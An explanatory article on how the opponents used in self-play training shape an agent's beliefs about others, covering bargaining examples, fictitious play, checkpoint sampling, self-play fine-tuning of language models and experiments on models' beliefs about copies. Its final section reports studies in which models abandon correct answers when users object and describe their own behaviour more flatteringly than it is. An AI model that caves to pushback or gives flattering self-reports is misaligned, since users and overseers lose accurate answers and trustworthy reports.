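# Training on Self-Generated Games: Distribution Shift and Biased Beliefs About Opponents

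## How an agent's training games become its beliefs about opponents

In self-play, an artificial agent trains by playing games in which copies or earlier versions of itself take the other roles. Arthur Samuel used it for a checkers program in the 1950s. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies better than those of human experts. The opponents are easy to produce, and they improve along with the learner. When copies are unsuitable, developers use hand-written opponents, or a language model that plays the customer when they train a support agent.

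All these arrangements share a weakness. During training, the agent meets other agents only in games that its developers set up, but after release it meets people or programs from other companies. Its beliefs about how others behave can be accurate for the training opponents but wrong for the new ones. Developers can't detect this problem from training scores, because the beliefs are accurate during training.

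### A bargaining game

Two agents have 100 points to divide. The opponent opens either firmly or softly, and then the learner makes a demand. A fair demand of 50 always succeeds. A high demand of 80 succeeds against a yielding opponent, but a firm opponent refuses it and the learner gets nothing.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. "Always demand 80" and "demand 80 unless the opening was firm" are both policies. A trajectory is the record of one game, which here consists of the opening, the demand and the points, in order. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many games, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, which can later serve as an opponent. The policies available as opponents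 form the opponent pool, and the probabilities with which they appear in the training games are the training mixture.

Developers choose very different mixtures of training opponents. For the card game Skyjo, *SkyNet* (2026) uses the current policy as the opponent in 70 percent of self-play games and an earlier checkpoint in the other 30 percent, and adds six hand-written opponents, mainly in the early stages. For another card game, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training against the current policy alone, saved checkpoints, and a single scripted player. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the learner faces one opponent per game, and that opponent stays fixed until the game ends. A fixed opponent turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem. The opponent becomes part of the learner's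 environment, like the shuffle of a deck, so the ordinary theory of learning in an uncertain environment applies.

The best response to an opponent, or to a mixture of opponents, is the policy that scores highest against it. The high demand is the best response to a yielding opponent, and the fair demand is the best response to a firm one. If the learner cannot tell which it faces, and the opponent is yielding with probability *p*, the high demand earns 80*p* on average and the fair demand earns 50, so the high demand is better only when *p* exceeds 50/80, or 0.625.

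Distribution shift is a difference between the situations or opponents an agent meets in training and those it meets in deployment. Suppose that 90 percent of opponents in the training pool yield to a high demand, but only 20 percent of the people the agent meets after release do. With the same network and the same rules, the high demand averages 72 points in training and 16 in deployment, while the fair demand would have earned 50 in both.

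### Beliefs in the output and beliefs in the behaviour

Some agents have a component dedicated to producing beliefs. One such agent is Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It plays Stratego, a board wargame in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. A belief network uses the information visible to a player to assign probabilities to the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The network is trained on the program's own self-play games, where the true types are recorded, so its probabilities reflect how Ataraxos itself plays, whoever the opponent is. Before each move, the program samples possible arrangements from this network, simulates play after each candidate move using its own move network for both sides, and compares the results. Sokota and colleagues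 note that the resulting values approximate self-play values whatever policy the actual opponent follows.

Beliefs can also be implicit. A policy that always demands 80 stores no probability that the opponent will yield, yet it is optimal only if that probability is above 0.625. The behaviour does not reveal a more exact belief, since it fits both 0.65 and 0.99, and it also fits a badly trained network with no coherent belief. The move network of Ataraxos has implicit beliefs of this kind. In one test, Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned starting arrangements with random ones in a version trained on less hardware, and playing strength rose much less over the run. They attribute this both to the weakness of random arrangements and to the "bad assumptions" about the opponent's pieces that the move network learns from them. This was a single training run that does not separate the two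 causes, so the effect of the bad assumptions alone remains unknown.

An agent's belief that its opponents play as it does need not badly hurt its results. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, although it did not adapt to him and he was free to adapt to it. Stratego is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a policy close to a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating alone) loses little to any opponent, so it hardly matters who the opponent is. But in bargaining and cooperation, the best action depends on the partner, so an agent with a wrong belief about its partner loses points directly.

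### Why the training mixture becomes the prior

Write θ for the type of the opponent, which in training means whichever policy came out of the pool, *p*(θ) for the training mixture, and *R* for the learner's score. A policy π then earns on average

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[R\mid\pi,\theta\right],$$

and training pushes this number up. No opponent from outside the pool enters the sum, and each one inside it counts in proportion to how often it appears. An agent that must name its demand blind can do no better than the demand with the highest average. In the bargaining pool it learns to demand 80 from everybody.

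Memory changes the answer. An agent with memory can let its action depend on the history *h*, which is everything it has seen and done so far in the game. Consider all the training games that pass through one particular history. Among them, the share in which the opponent is of type θ is

$$p(\theta\mid h)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_k P(o_k\mid\theta,h_{<k})}{\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\prod_k P(o_k\mid\theta',h_{<k})},$$

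where *o<sub>k</sub>* is the agent's *k*-th observation and *h<sub><k</sub>* is all that came before it, the agent's own actions included. This is Bayes' rule with the training mixture as the prior. The probabilities of the agent's own actions stand in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, since the agent chose those actions without knowing the type. The average value of an action *a* at this point is

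$$\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid h)\,Q(h,a,\theta),$$

with *Q* for the score to expect against type θ from there on. A policy that maximises *J* must pick the action with the highest such value at every history that it reaches. A Bayesian who started from the prior *p*(θ) would do the same.

The network doesn't need Bayes' rule programmed in, because among the training games that reach a given history, the opponent types already occur in the proportions that the rule prescribes. The network only has to fit those games. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for tasks in general, of which opponents are one case. It also proves the matching result for explicit beliefs. If a network has to predict the next observation, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture of all the types' predictions,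 weighted by *p*(θ | *h*), has the lowest average penalty. A belief network and a move network trained on the same games should therefore end up with the same prior.

Ortega and colleagues use a coin of unknown bias as a small example. When every bias is equally likely in training, the exact Bayesian probability of heads after three heads in three tosses is 4/5. They trained a memory network of 20 units on ten-toss sequences from such coins, and its internal states formed the same lattice of head and tail counts that the exact solution uses.

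Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian solution: ten prediction problems, and four in which the agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Over ten training runs per task, the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the optimum. The tasks are tiny, with 20-step episodes and no opponent, so the results establish the principle only under favourable conditions.

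The cleanest evidence on beliefs about other agents comes from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018). They built "species" of simple agents that move around a grid using five possible actions. Agents of one species nearly always repeat a single favourite action, while agents of another mix their actions freely. A separate network watched samples of an agent's behaviour and predicted its next action. After an agent has been seen going left once, the exact Bayesian probability that it goes left again is about 0.96 for the repetitive species and 0.25 for the mixing species. Each network learned to approximate the answer for the species it was trained on. When a network was tested on a different species, its predictions got worse by about as much as a perfect Bayesian's would with the wrong prior, so the added error came mainly from the prior it had learned in training.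 A network trained on both species learned to expect either.

Reward-seeking agents show the same inference in a real game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose for 100 rounds whether to cooperate or defect. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed opponents. Each simple opponent was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners received no label identifying their opponent. In a separate run with only the simple opponents, agents worked out within a single game which opponent they faced and moved to the best response against it.

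The learners came to cooperate when they trained with the full mixture of opponents and weren't told which one they faced. When Weis and colleagues revealed the opponent's identity at the start of each game, or removed the simple opponents, the learners ended up defecting against each other. They argue that an agent which adapts during a game can be pressured by a partner that has learned to exploit the adaptation, and that two agents pressuring each other in this way push each other towards cooperation. However, the simple opponents in the tests came from the same family as those in training, so the experiment shows that the agents can infer which opponent from the pool they face, but not how they would fare against an unfamiliar kind of opponent.

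The argument rests on assumptions that often hold only approximately in practice. There must be enough training games for the sampled average to match the true one, which is hardest for rare opponents. The network and its memory must be large enough to represent the optimal policy, and training must find that policy. The agent must also explore by trying actions that look inferior at the time. If it stops making fair demands early in training, it will never learn after which openings such demands succeed. Ortega and colleagues handle this by starting from random play and slowly reducing the randomness. Finally, the training mixture must stay fixed. In self-play it changes as the learner improves, so "the prior" is a less precise description of what the agent learns.

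### How fast evidence corrects a wrong prior

Back to the bargain, with one addition. The opponent now makes up to two openings before the agent commits itself to a single demand. A firm opponent opens firmly with probability 0.8, and a yielding one does so with probability 0.3, as a bluff. After one firm opening the trained agent's probability for "yielding" is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.77,

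which is still above 0.625, so it demands 80. After two it is 0.56, and the agent settles for 50. An agent whose prior matched the deployment population would have asked for 50 from the start.

| Firm openings seen | "Yielding", prior 0.90 | Demand | "Yielding", prior 0.20 | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | high | 0.20 | fair |
| 1 | 0.77 | high | 0.09 | fair |
| 2 | 0.56 | fair | 0.03 | fair |

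If the agent always hears two openings, its best policy in training is to demand 80 unless both are firm. In deployment this policy averages about 41 points, compared with 16 for an agent that always demands 80, 50 for one that always makes a fair demand, and 51 for one with the right prior. A bigger concern is that backing down after two firm openings raises the average in the training pool only from 72.0 to 72.8. Because backing down adds less than one point in training, compared with 25 in deployment, an agent whose training stops slightly short of the optimum may never learn to do it.

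Each firm opening multiplies the odds of "yielding" by 3/8. From odds of 9 to 1, two firm openings are enough to change the demand. It would take five if 99 percent of the pool yielded, and seven if 99.9 percent did. If the pool held no firm opponents, no number of firm openings would change the demand, because a prior of zero stays at zero under any evidence. The agent would read every firm opening as a bluff, because every firm opening in its training games would have been one.

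Game theorists and AI researchers studied this kind of inference long before anyone trained a network to do it. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes the explicit version, type-based reasoning, in which the designer lists possible types of opponent and gives each a prior probability. The agent updates these probabilities after every move it observes and uses them to plan its own moves. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy prove that the agent's predictions of future play eventually become correct to any desired precision, provided that the opponent's type stays fixed, the true type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a probability above zero. For an agent trained by self-play, the true type may not be on the list, because the list contains only the types that were in the training pool.

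An agent's prior can affect its long-run payoffs even when the agent quickly identifies its opponent's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting the prior in 78 small two-player games. The opponent's true type was always among the ten the agent considered, and the agent often identified it within three to five rounds, but the choice of prior could still make a significant difference to payoffs in matches of up to 10,000 rounds. The prior shaped the agent's opening moves and the opponent responded to them, so play had already taken a different course by the time the belief was correct. Planning further ahead reduced the effect in some games and enlarged it in others. The agent computed Bayes' rule directly and each player had only two actions, so the size of the effect does not carry over to neural networks. The cause seems general, though, because early moves based on a wrong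 belief can still hurt payoffs in a repeated game after the belief is corrected.

### When two developers train separately

So far only one side has had a wrong prior. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers several developers who each release an agent to act for them, and treats the choice of agent as a move in a game among the developers. Even if the developers agree on a welfare function, a common measure of how good an outcome is for all of them together, their agents may still fail to work together for two reasons. First, many combinations of policies can serve the same welfare function, and a policy from one combination may do very badly with a partner from another. Second, agents hold private information, and the usual theory of such games assumes that all players start from the same prior about it, but nothing ensures that separately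 developed agents do. Clifton calls this second reason the prior selection problem.

In Clifton's example, one agent demands resources and threatens to do something harmful to both sides if refused. The target does not know whether the threatener has really committed itself to carrying this out. As an illustration, suppose the target loses 40 by giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out. It should then give in if the probability of a real commitment is above 0.4. A threatener that puts this probability at 0.6, and assumes that the target does too, expects the target to give in, so it commits itself. If the target's estimate is 0.2, it refuses and the threat is carried out, which is the worst result for both. This would not have happened if they had shared either estimate, because at 0.6 the target would have given in and at 0.2 the threatener would not have made the threat. Now suppose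 each estimate is the share of committed threateners in the pool of opponents that the agent's developer used for training. Each agent is then correct about its own training, and the threat is carried out because the pools differ.

In theory, experience does not always close such gaps. Albrecht and colleagues cite results by Nyarko and by Dekel and co-authors in which players who start with different priors can settle into play that is not a Nash equilibrium. A player's beliefs can agree with everything it observes and still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

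The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, objected in the comments that all this is a special case of something plainer: you do not know everything about the other player, and if you are wrong about them you can do arbitrarily badly. On this view the vocabulary of priors and equilibria adds little, and it invites solutions that work only for ideally rational agents. Clifton had some sympathy with this but gave two answers. Developers, unlike strangers, can arrange beforehand that their agents know the relevant facts about each other, for instance by agreeing on a procedure that turns jointly observed data into a common probability. And the formal statement makes it clear that better reasoning alone will not remove the problem, since two flawless Bayesians with different priors can still end in conflict. (The critic had conceded that second benefit, and remarked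 on the first that developers who can coordinate so closely might as well release one agent instead of two.)

The critic seems right that ignorance of the other player is the broader problem. But the idea of a prior is still useful for agents trained by self-play, because it lets us predict the direction of their mistakes: they will expect opponents to play more like the agents in their own training pool than those opponents really do.

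### Three different errors

The agent that mistakes firm opponents for yielding ones knows how both types behave. Its only error is in the probability it assigns to each. Evidence from the game can correct this error at the speed worked out above, unless the training pool left out the opponent's true type.

An agent can also meet a situation that it never saw in training. If the pool had contained only yielding opponents that always opened softly, the agent would see its first firm opening after release. No term in *J* depends on what the policy does there, so every response gets the same training score, and it makes no sense to ask what the prior implies. The network will still produce a demand, but Ortega and colleagues observe that its accuracy on such inputs depends on how well it generalises. Networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20-step episodes still behaved sensibly over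 30 steps in their examples. Sokota and colleagues trained their belief network with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to prepare it for positions that only very different players, such as humans, would bring about.

The remaining error is misreading what a move means. Suppose the deployed population is 90 percent yielding, exactly like the pool, but its members consider a firm opening polite, so both types open firmly 80 percent of the time. The opening now carries no information about an opponent's type. After two firm openings, the trained agent still lowers its probability that the opponent is the yielding type to 0.56 and asks for 50, when the high demand would have averaged 72. It loses 22 points because the signal's meaning has changed, even though its belief about the mix of opponents was correct and it had met the situation many times. Conventions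 that copies of an agent develop among themselves fail with strangers for the same reason.

Agents can also misread their own moves. In the derivation above, the agent's actions drop out of Bayes' rule because it chose them without knowing the opponent's type, and Ortega and colleagues make the same point by treating past actions as interventions instead of observations. But a model that learns to imitate an expert who did know the type can treat its own actions as evidence. In the expert's games, a high demand was a sign that the opponent would yield, so when the model makes a high demand, it can become more confident that the opponent will yield, even though the opponent has not yet done anything.

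## Learning against earlier versions of oneself

An agent can be trained in games where all the other players are its predecessors, meaning earlier checkpoints or earlier model generations of the same agent. Training then moves the agent towards the best response to those predecessors, and the data contain no examples of how the current version would behave as an opponent. After release, the agent can therefore act as if it were playing a predecessor, whoever the opponent is.

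Suppose that in the bargaining game last week's checkpoint yields to a high demand 90 percent of the time, while the current policy yields only half the time. A learner that trains against the checkpoint demands 80, which averages only 40 points against a copy of the current policy, 10 fewer than a fair demand. (Sometimes the lag is deliberate: certain methods for cooperative games have the agent interpret moves with a predecessor's beliefs, so that copies do not develop private signals.)

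### Old opponents and old recordings

The policy in the opponent's seat can be out of date, and so can the recording of the game from which the agent learns.

The age of an opponent depends on how often the developers save checkpoints and how they choose among them. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, where simulated robots learn to box, fence and wrestle, the current policy joins the opponent pool every 2,000 updates, so the newest opponent is up to about 2,000 updates old. The developers use the newest opponent with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and otherwise pick uniformly among the older checkpoints. If that probability is 0.7, opponents at the end of a run of 70,000 updates are on average about 10,500 updates old.

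Some algorithms learn from games played by an earlier version of the policy. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes two common cases. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, makes several updates from one batch of games, so the later updates use games played by an older policy. In IMPALA, a system for training on many machines, separate programs play the games with copies of the policy that may be older than the central learner's version. Both methods calculate the ratio between the new policy's probability of choosing a recorded action and the old policy's. PPO uses this ratio to limit how much one batch can change the policy, and IMPALA uses it to correct the estimated values.

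This ratio corrects only for the learner's own actions. If the learner played a copy of itself and has changed since, the opponent's recorded moves are still those of the old copy. In the bargaining example, reweighting the learner's demands would not alter the 90 percent of recorded games in which the opponent yielded. If the current policy has just played last week's checkpoint, the ratio has nothing to correct, even though the opponent is old.

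### Rock, paper, scissors

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates what happens when each generation trains only against the one immediately before it. If the first generation always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each generation always beats its predecessor but always loses to the version two generations back, as scissors loses to rock. It draws with the version three generations back because the two have the same policy.

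A developer who compares each version only with the previous one sees a 100 percent win rate at every step, even though the versions make no overall progress. Each version also had an accurate belief about its training opponent. The third correctly believed that its opponent would play paper, so it plays scissors and loses to an opponent that has switched to rock.

Most real games contain such cycles, but some ways of playing are also better against every opponent. A new version may beat its predecessor because it plays better overall or because it has found the counter to that one policy, and the win rate against the predecessor is not enough to tell which.

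### Believing in the average of the past

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the whole history. Each player assumes that the other will choose among its moves in the proportions in which it has chosen them so far, and plays the best response to that average. If *y<sub>k</sub>* is the opponent's move in round *k* and BR stands for the best response, the player's next move is

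$$x_{t+1}\in\mathrm{BR}(\bar y_t),\qquad \bar y_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}y_k,$$

and the opponent does the same with the average of the player's moves.

Two players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Both open with rock, then play the best response to the average of the other's past moves, breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Both therefore make the same moves: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers and so on. After nine rounds, an opponent that knew the averages could win 0.22 points per game against a policy that plays them. After 100 rounds, the averages are 40 percent rock, 27 percent paper and 33 percent scissors, and the opponent could win only 0.07. This amount is the policy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a fixed policy compared with equilibrium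 play.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the exploitability of the averages always falls to zero in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Her proof guarantees only slow convergence. If one player has *m* moves and the other has *n*, it bounds the exploitability after *t* rounds by a multiple of *t* to the power −1/(*m*+*n*−2), so halving the bound in rock-paper-scissors takes 16 times as many rounds. In the run above, halving the actual exploitability takes about four times as many.

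The averages converge, but the moves do not. After the hundredth round, each player expects the opponent to play paper 27 percent of the time, but the opponent plays it in each of the next 21 rounds. Fictitious play therefore gives players accurate beliefs about long-run frequencies but poor ones about the next move. For the same reason, if a developer trains this way and releases only the final policy, an opponent can beat it every time. The equilibrium is the mixture of all the policies, which the developer can play by drawing one at random before each game.

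Outside zero-sum games, the averages can fail to converge. In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 example, two players each name a number from 1 to 3. The first scores a point if the numbers match, and the second scores a point if its number is one higher than the first player's, with 1 following 3. In equilibrium, both name each number a third of the time. If they use fictitious play, starting from 1 and settling ties in favour of the lower number, the first pair of moves lasts 1 round, and the pairs after it last 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 39 and 58 rounds. Each stretch is about one and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest keeps making up about a third of the history and pulling the averages away from equilibrium. The second player names 2 in 62 percent of these 165 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, the stretches grow by only two rounds at a time, so each new one makes up a smaller share of the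 history.

Bargaining and cooperation are not zero-sum either. Averaging over past selves may still work there, but Robinson's theorem gives no assurance that it will.

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) describes a method meant to reduce the lag. The player first predicts the opponent's best response to the player's own average so far. It adds this response to the opponent's average, as if the opponent had already made the move, and then plays the best response to the updated average. Answering the predicted response alone does not work. With the same opening and the same rule for ties, the moves in rock-paper-scissors are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock. After six rounds the averages are exactly one third each. This takes ten best-response calculations, two for each round after the first. With ten calculations, plain fictitious play produces three rocks,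 three papers and five scissors, an average that an opponent could beat by 0.18 points per game.

Cloud and colleagues proved that their anticipatory method converges in every two-player zero-sum game, with the same worst-case bound as the original. They also compared the two methods on 1,000 random games with 30 moves per player, allowing each method the same number of best-response calculations. The anticipatory method was ahead in half of the games after about six calculations and in essentially all of them after 130.

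The advantage of the anticipatory version was less reliable with neural networks. Each training run produced 11 policies, each trained against a mixture of the earlier ones, and each method was run ten times. In a small fighting game with 20 points at stake, the anticipatory version's worst-case score was −7.4, compared with −10.6 for fictitious play. In a game about collecting rocks, papers and scissors on a grid, the two methods were equally exploitable, and the policies from ordinary fictitious play were slightly stronger in direct matches. Eleven policies is a small number, and in the random games too, fictitious play won a fair share of the comparisons until the number of steps was much larger.

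### Which past selves to train against

Researchers usually keep old checkpoints in the pool to prevent forgetting. As Samvelyan explains, an agent that plays only its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies and lose the ability to beat versions it once beat. Training against all past versions with equal probability, as in fictitious self-play, removes the incentive to cycle. But many of those versions are weak, and the learner gains little from playing them.

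Prioritised fictitious self-play, which DeepMind used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, chooses opponents by how well the learner does against them. If *x<sub>B</sub>* is the learner's win rate against checkpoint *B*, the probability of drawing *B* is

$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C}f(x_C)}.$$

With *f*(*x*) = (1−*x*)<sup>*p*</sup>, the learner mostly plays the opponents that beat it, and a larger *p* concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With *f*(*x*) = *x*(1−*x*), it mostly plays opponents of about its own strength.

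For example, a learner might train against a pool of four checkpoints and beat them, from oldest to newest, in 95, 20, 80 and 50 percent of games. The second-oldest is the kind of opponent that a cycle produces, an early version whose style the learner no longer knows how to answer. The sampling rules divide the training games as follows.

| Rule | Oldest (wins 95%) | Second-oldest (wins 20%) | Third-oldest (wins 80%) | Newest (wins 50%) |
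|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Recency-weighted, 0.7 on the newest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Prioritised, (1−*x*)² | 0.3% | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| Prioritised, *x*(1−*x*) | 8% | 26% | 26% | 40% |

Since the training mixture becomes the agent's prior, these percentages are also its beliefs about opponents. An agent trained under (1−*x*)² learns to expect the second-oldest checkpoint in about two games out of three, although no population outside the training program has that mix of opponents. The rule gives the agent more practice where it is weak, and in a zero-sum game the odd prior may do little harm. In bargaining or cooperation, however, it would make the agent too suspicious or too cautious. The weights also change with the win rates, and the learner stops playing a checkpoint it always beats until someone measures the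 win rate again.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery* reports that final policies trained with recency weighting won or drew more than half of their games against every checkpoint tested, over three training runs and 1,000 games per pairing. In the boxing game, they beat every earlier checkpoint in over 80 percent of games. So these agents had not forgotten how to play against earlier versions of themselves. But the games may have had no serious cycles, in which case training against only the latest copy would have worked just as well.

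*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* directly compares the rules for choosing opponents, using a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. Aalok Patwa trained one PPO agent against its current policy and another against opponents drawn from the current policy and up to 20 earlier checkpoints. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three scripted players. "Random" picks any legal play, "Greedy" makes the weakest play available, and "Smart" follows hand-written rules about which cards to save. An agent no better than its opponents would win 25 percent of its games.

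| Trained against | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Current policy and checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |

Current-policy training came out ahead on all three measures. Patwa suggests that old checkpoints make mistakes which the learner can already punish, so that part of the training budget goes into "stale mistakes" instead of the learner's present weaknesses. (An agent trained only against Smart did worse than both, even against Smart.)

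The evidence is thin, though. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Patwa does not report how much results vary between runs. Chance in the test games alone could produce gaps of this size. With 1,000 games per figure, the standard error of each difference is between 1.4 and 2.2 points, and the differences are 1.4, 3.2 and 2.9 points. A second learning algorithm gave the same order with wider gaps, of 3.7 to 6.1 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

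The comparison is also confounded by the amount of training data. When the current policy fills all four seats, the algorithm learns from the decisions in every seat, but when checkpoints fill the other seats, it learns only from those the learner controls. The two agents played the same number of games, but the one trained against its current policy may have learned from up to four times as many decisions, which alone could explain its lead.

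The results are also weak evidence about forgetting, because Patwa's scripted players were not past versions of the agent and did not search for its weaknesses. A pool protects against cycles, but that benefit can't appear in a test without cycles. Each agent trained for about 320,000 games on a laptop, and Patwa expects that the variety of a pool may help more in longer training. For a short run against opponents of ordinary skill, current-policy self-play looks like a reasonable default.

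### Language models that learn from their predecessors' text

Developers have applied the same scheme to text. In Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced, the opponent is the model from the previous iteration. It writes an answer *y*′ to a prompt *x* for which the developers already have a human answer *y*. The new model then learns to tell the two apart, by making the human answer more probable, relative to the old model, than the machine answer. With θ<sub>t</sub> for the old model's parameters, θ for the new ones and λ for a positive constant, training minimises

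$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The new model becomes the opponent in the next iteration. Chen and colleagues proved that the process can converge only when the model writes answers with the same probabilities as the human data. Starting from a model with 7 billion parameters and 50,000 human answers, they raised its average score on standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Training further on the human answers alone did not improve the scores and sometimes lowered them.

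At each iteration, the model learns how its current answers differ from human ones, not what is wrong with its answers in general, and the next iteration brings a different set of differences. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found unstable results when running SPIN on another 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average over ten benchmarks started at 48.42 and was 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57 over five iterations. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from a peak of 40.26 to 34.70, below where it had started.

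Wang and colleagues blame the objective for the zigzagging scores. If the machine answer is identical to the human one, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is log 2 for every θ, so training has no direction. This is correct for identical answers, but the explanation seems incomplete. When the model only matches the human *probabilities*, the two answers to a prompt will usually still differ. Because ℓ is curved, moving away from the current model then raises the average loss, so the objective still has a minimum at the human probabilities. The scores also zigzagged from the start, long before the model could have written like its human examples.

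Their observation that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers may explain more, since the gap can widen while both become less probable. In their SPIN run, the human answers did become less probable, though more slowly than the machine ones. SPACE avoids this by classifying each answer separately as human-written or not, so it raises the probability of human answers and lowers that of machine answers independently. Its average score rose at every iteration and reached 52.43.

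Other remedies change which predecessors supply the text. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that the published SPIN code differs from the published algorithm by drawing the machine answers equally from the last two iterations. Their tests on a 2-billion-parameter model supported using this mixture over the latest iteration alone. They also tried full fictitious play, which draws equally from all earlier iterations, and judged it a viable alternative from the third iteration on. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) instead adds a comparison between the latest machine answers and answers from the initial model. Because the initial model never changes, this comparison still guides training after the gap between the latest answers and the human ones has closed.

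The age of the recordings also matters. Wang and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on a fixed set of machine answers. They trained another on new answers that the latest model wrote after the first iteration. Repeated training on the fixed set improved scores at first, but they levelled off below those reached with new answers. In this setting the stored text is the opponent, so reusing it means the model plays against an increasingly outdated version of itself.

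### What a language model assumes about another model

A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about AI systems before it interacts with one. Its expectations of that system can come from this text, from its own training dialogues, or from the prompt's description of the system. Two recent experiments are relevant to how these expectations form.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 play a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, a player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the players. With two players, each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the other does. But if both contribute everything, they get 16 points each, compared with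 10 if neither contributes. A selfish player that expects its counterpart to make exactly the same choice should therefore contribute everything.

Each model read in its prompt that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. In the two-player games, the claim that it was playing itself was false. The description of the opponent changed contributions by up to 4 points per round, but the direction depended on the other instructions. When both players were instructed to maximise their own payoff, all four models contributed more if told they were playing themselves, by 2.0 to 3.3 points on average. With instructions to put the common good first, three of the four tended to contribute less if told this.

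Small changes to the set-up removed much of this pattern. Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of the opponent's name in every round and no longer asked for reasons. When both models were told to be selfish, the differences shrank to about half a point, and for two of the models they changed sign. In games where each model played three actual copies of itself, Claude Sonnet 4, when told to favour the common good, contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was also told it was playing itself. In the two-player games, it had contributed less when told it was playing itself. Only some of the comparisons in each of the three studies were statistically significant.

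These results give little evidence of a stable belief about copies. No condition named a different model, so the models may also have reacted to seeing any model's name, not just their own. The experiment does establish that a few words about the opponent's identity can change how a model plays before the opponent has moved. In the first study, the gap for three of the models was already 2 to 3 points in the opening round.

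In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked what models know about their own behaviour. They ran nine sets of tests on 12 model configurations from six laboratories. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The models then predicted their own rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

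Models scored 0.04 when they predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. When asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", they scored 0.28, which is not significantly different from 0.24. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answer did, at 0.35, though averaging many answers also removes noise. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers against the behaviour of every model. The answers scored 0.27 against the model's own behaviour and 0.25 against the behaviour of the others.

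Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a general picture of how AI assistants behave and almost no separate picture of themselves. The main effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was a more flattering answer. On tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the predicted rate was 0.15 lower. If models use the same general picture for a counterpart, they will predict the behaviour of an average AI system and miss whatever is peculiar to that counterpart. The picture may also be out of date, because a model's training text can only describe systems that existed before that model. This is an inference, since neither experiment measured the age of the systems on which the picture is based.

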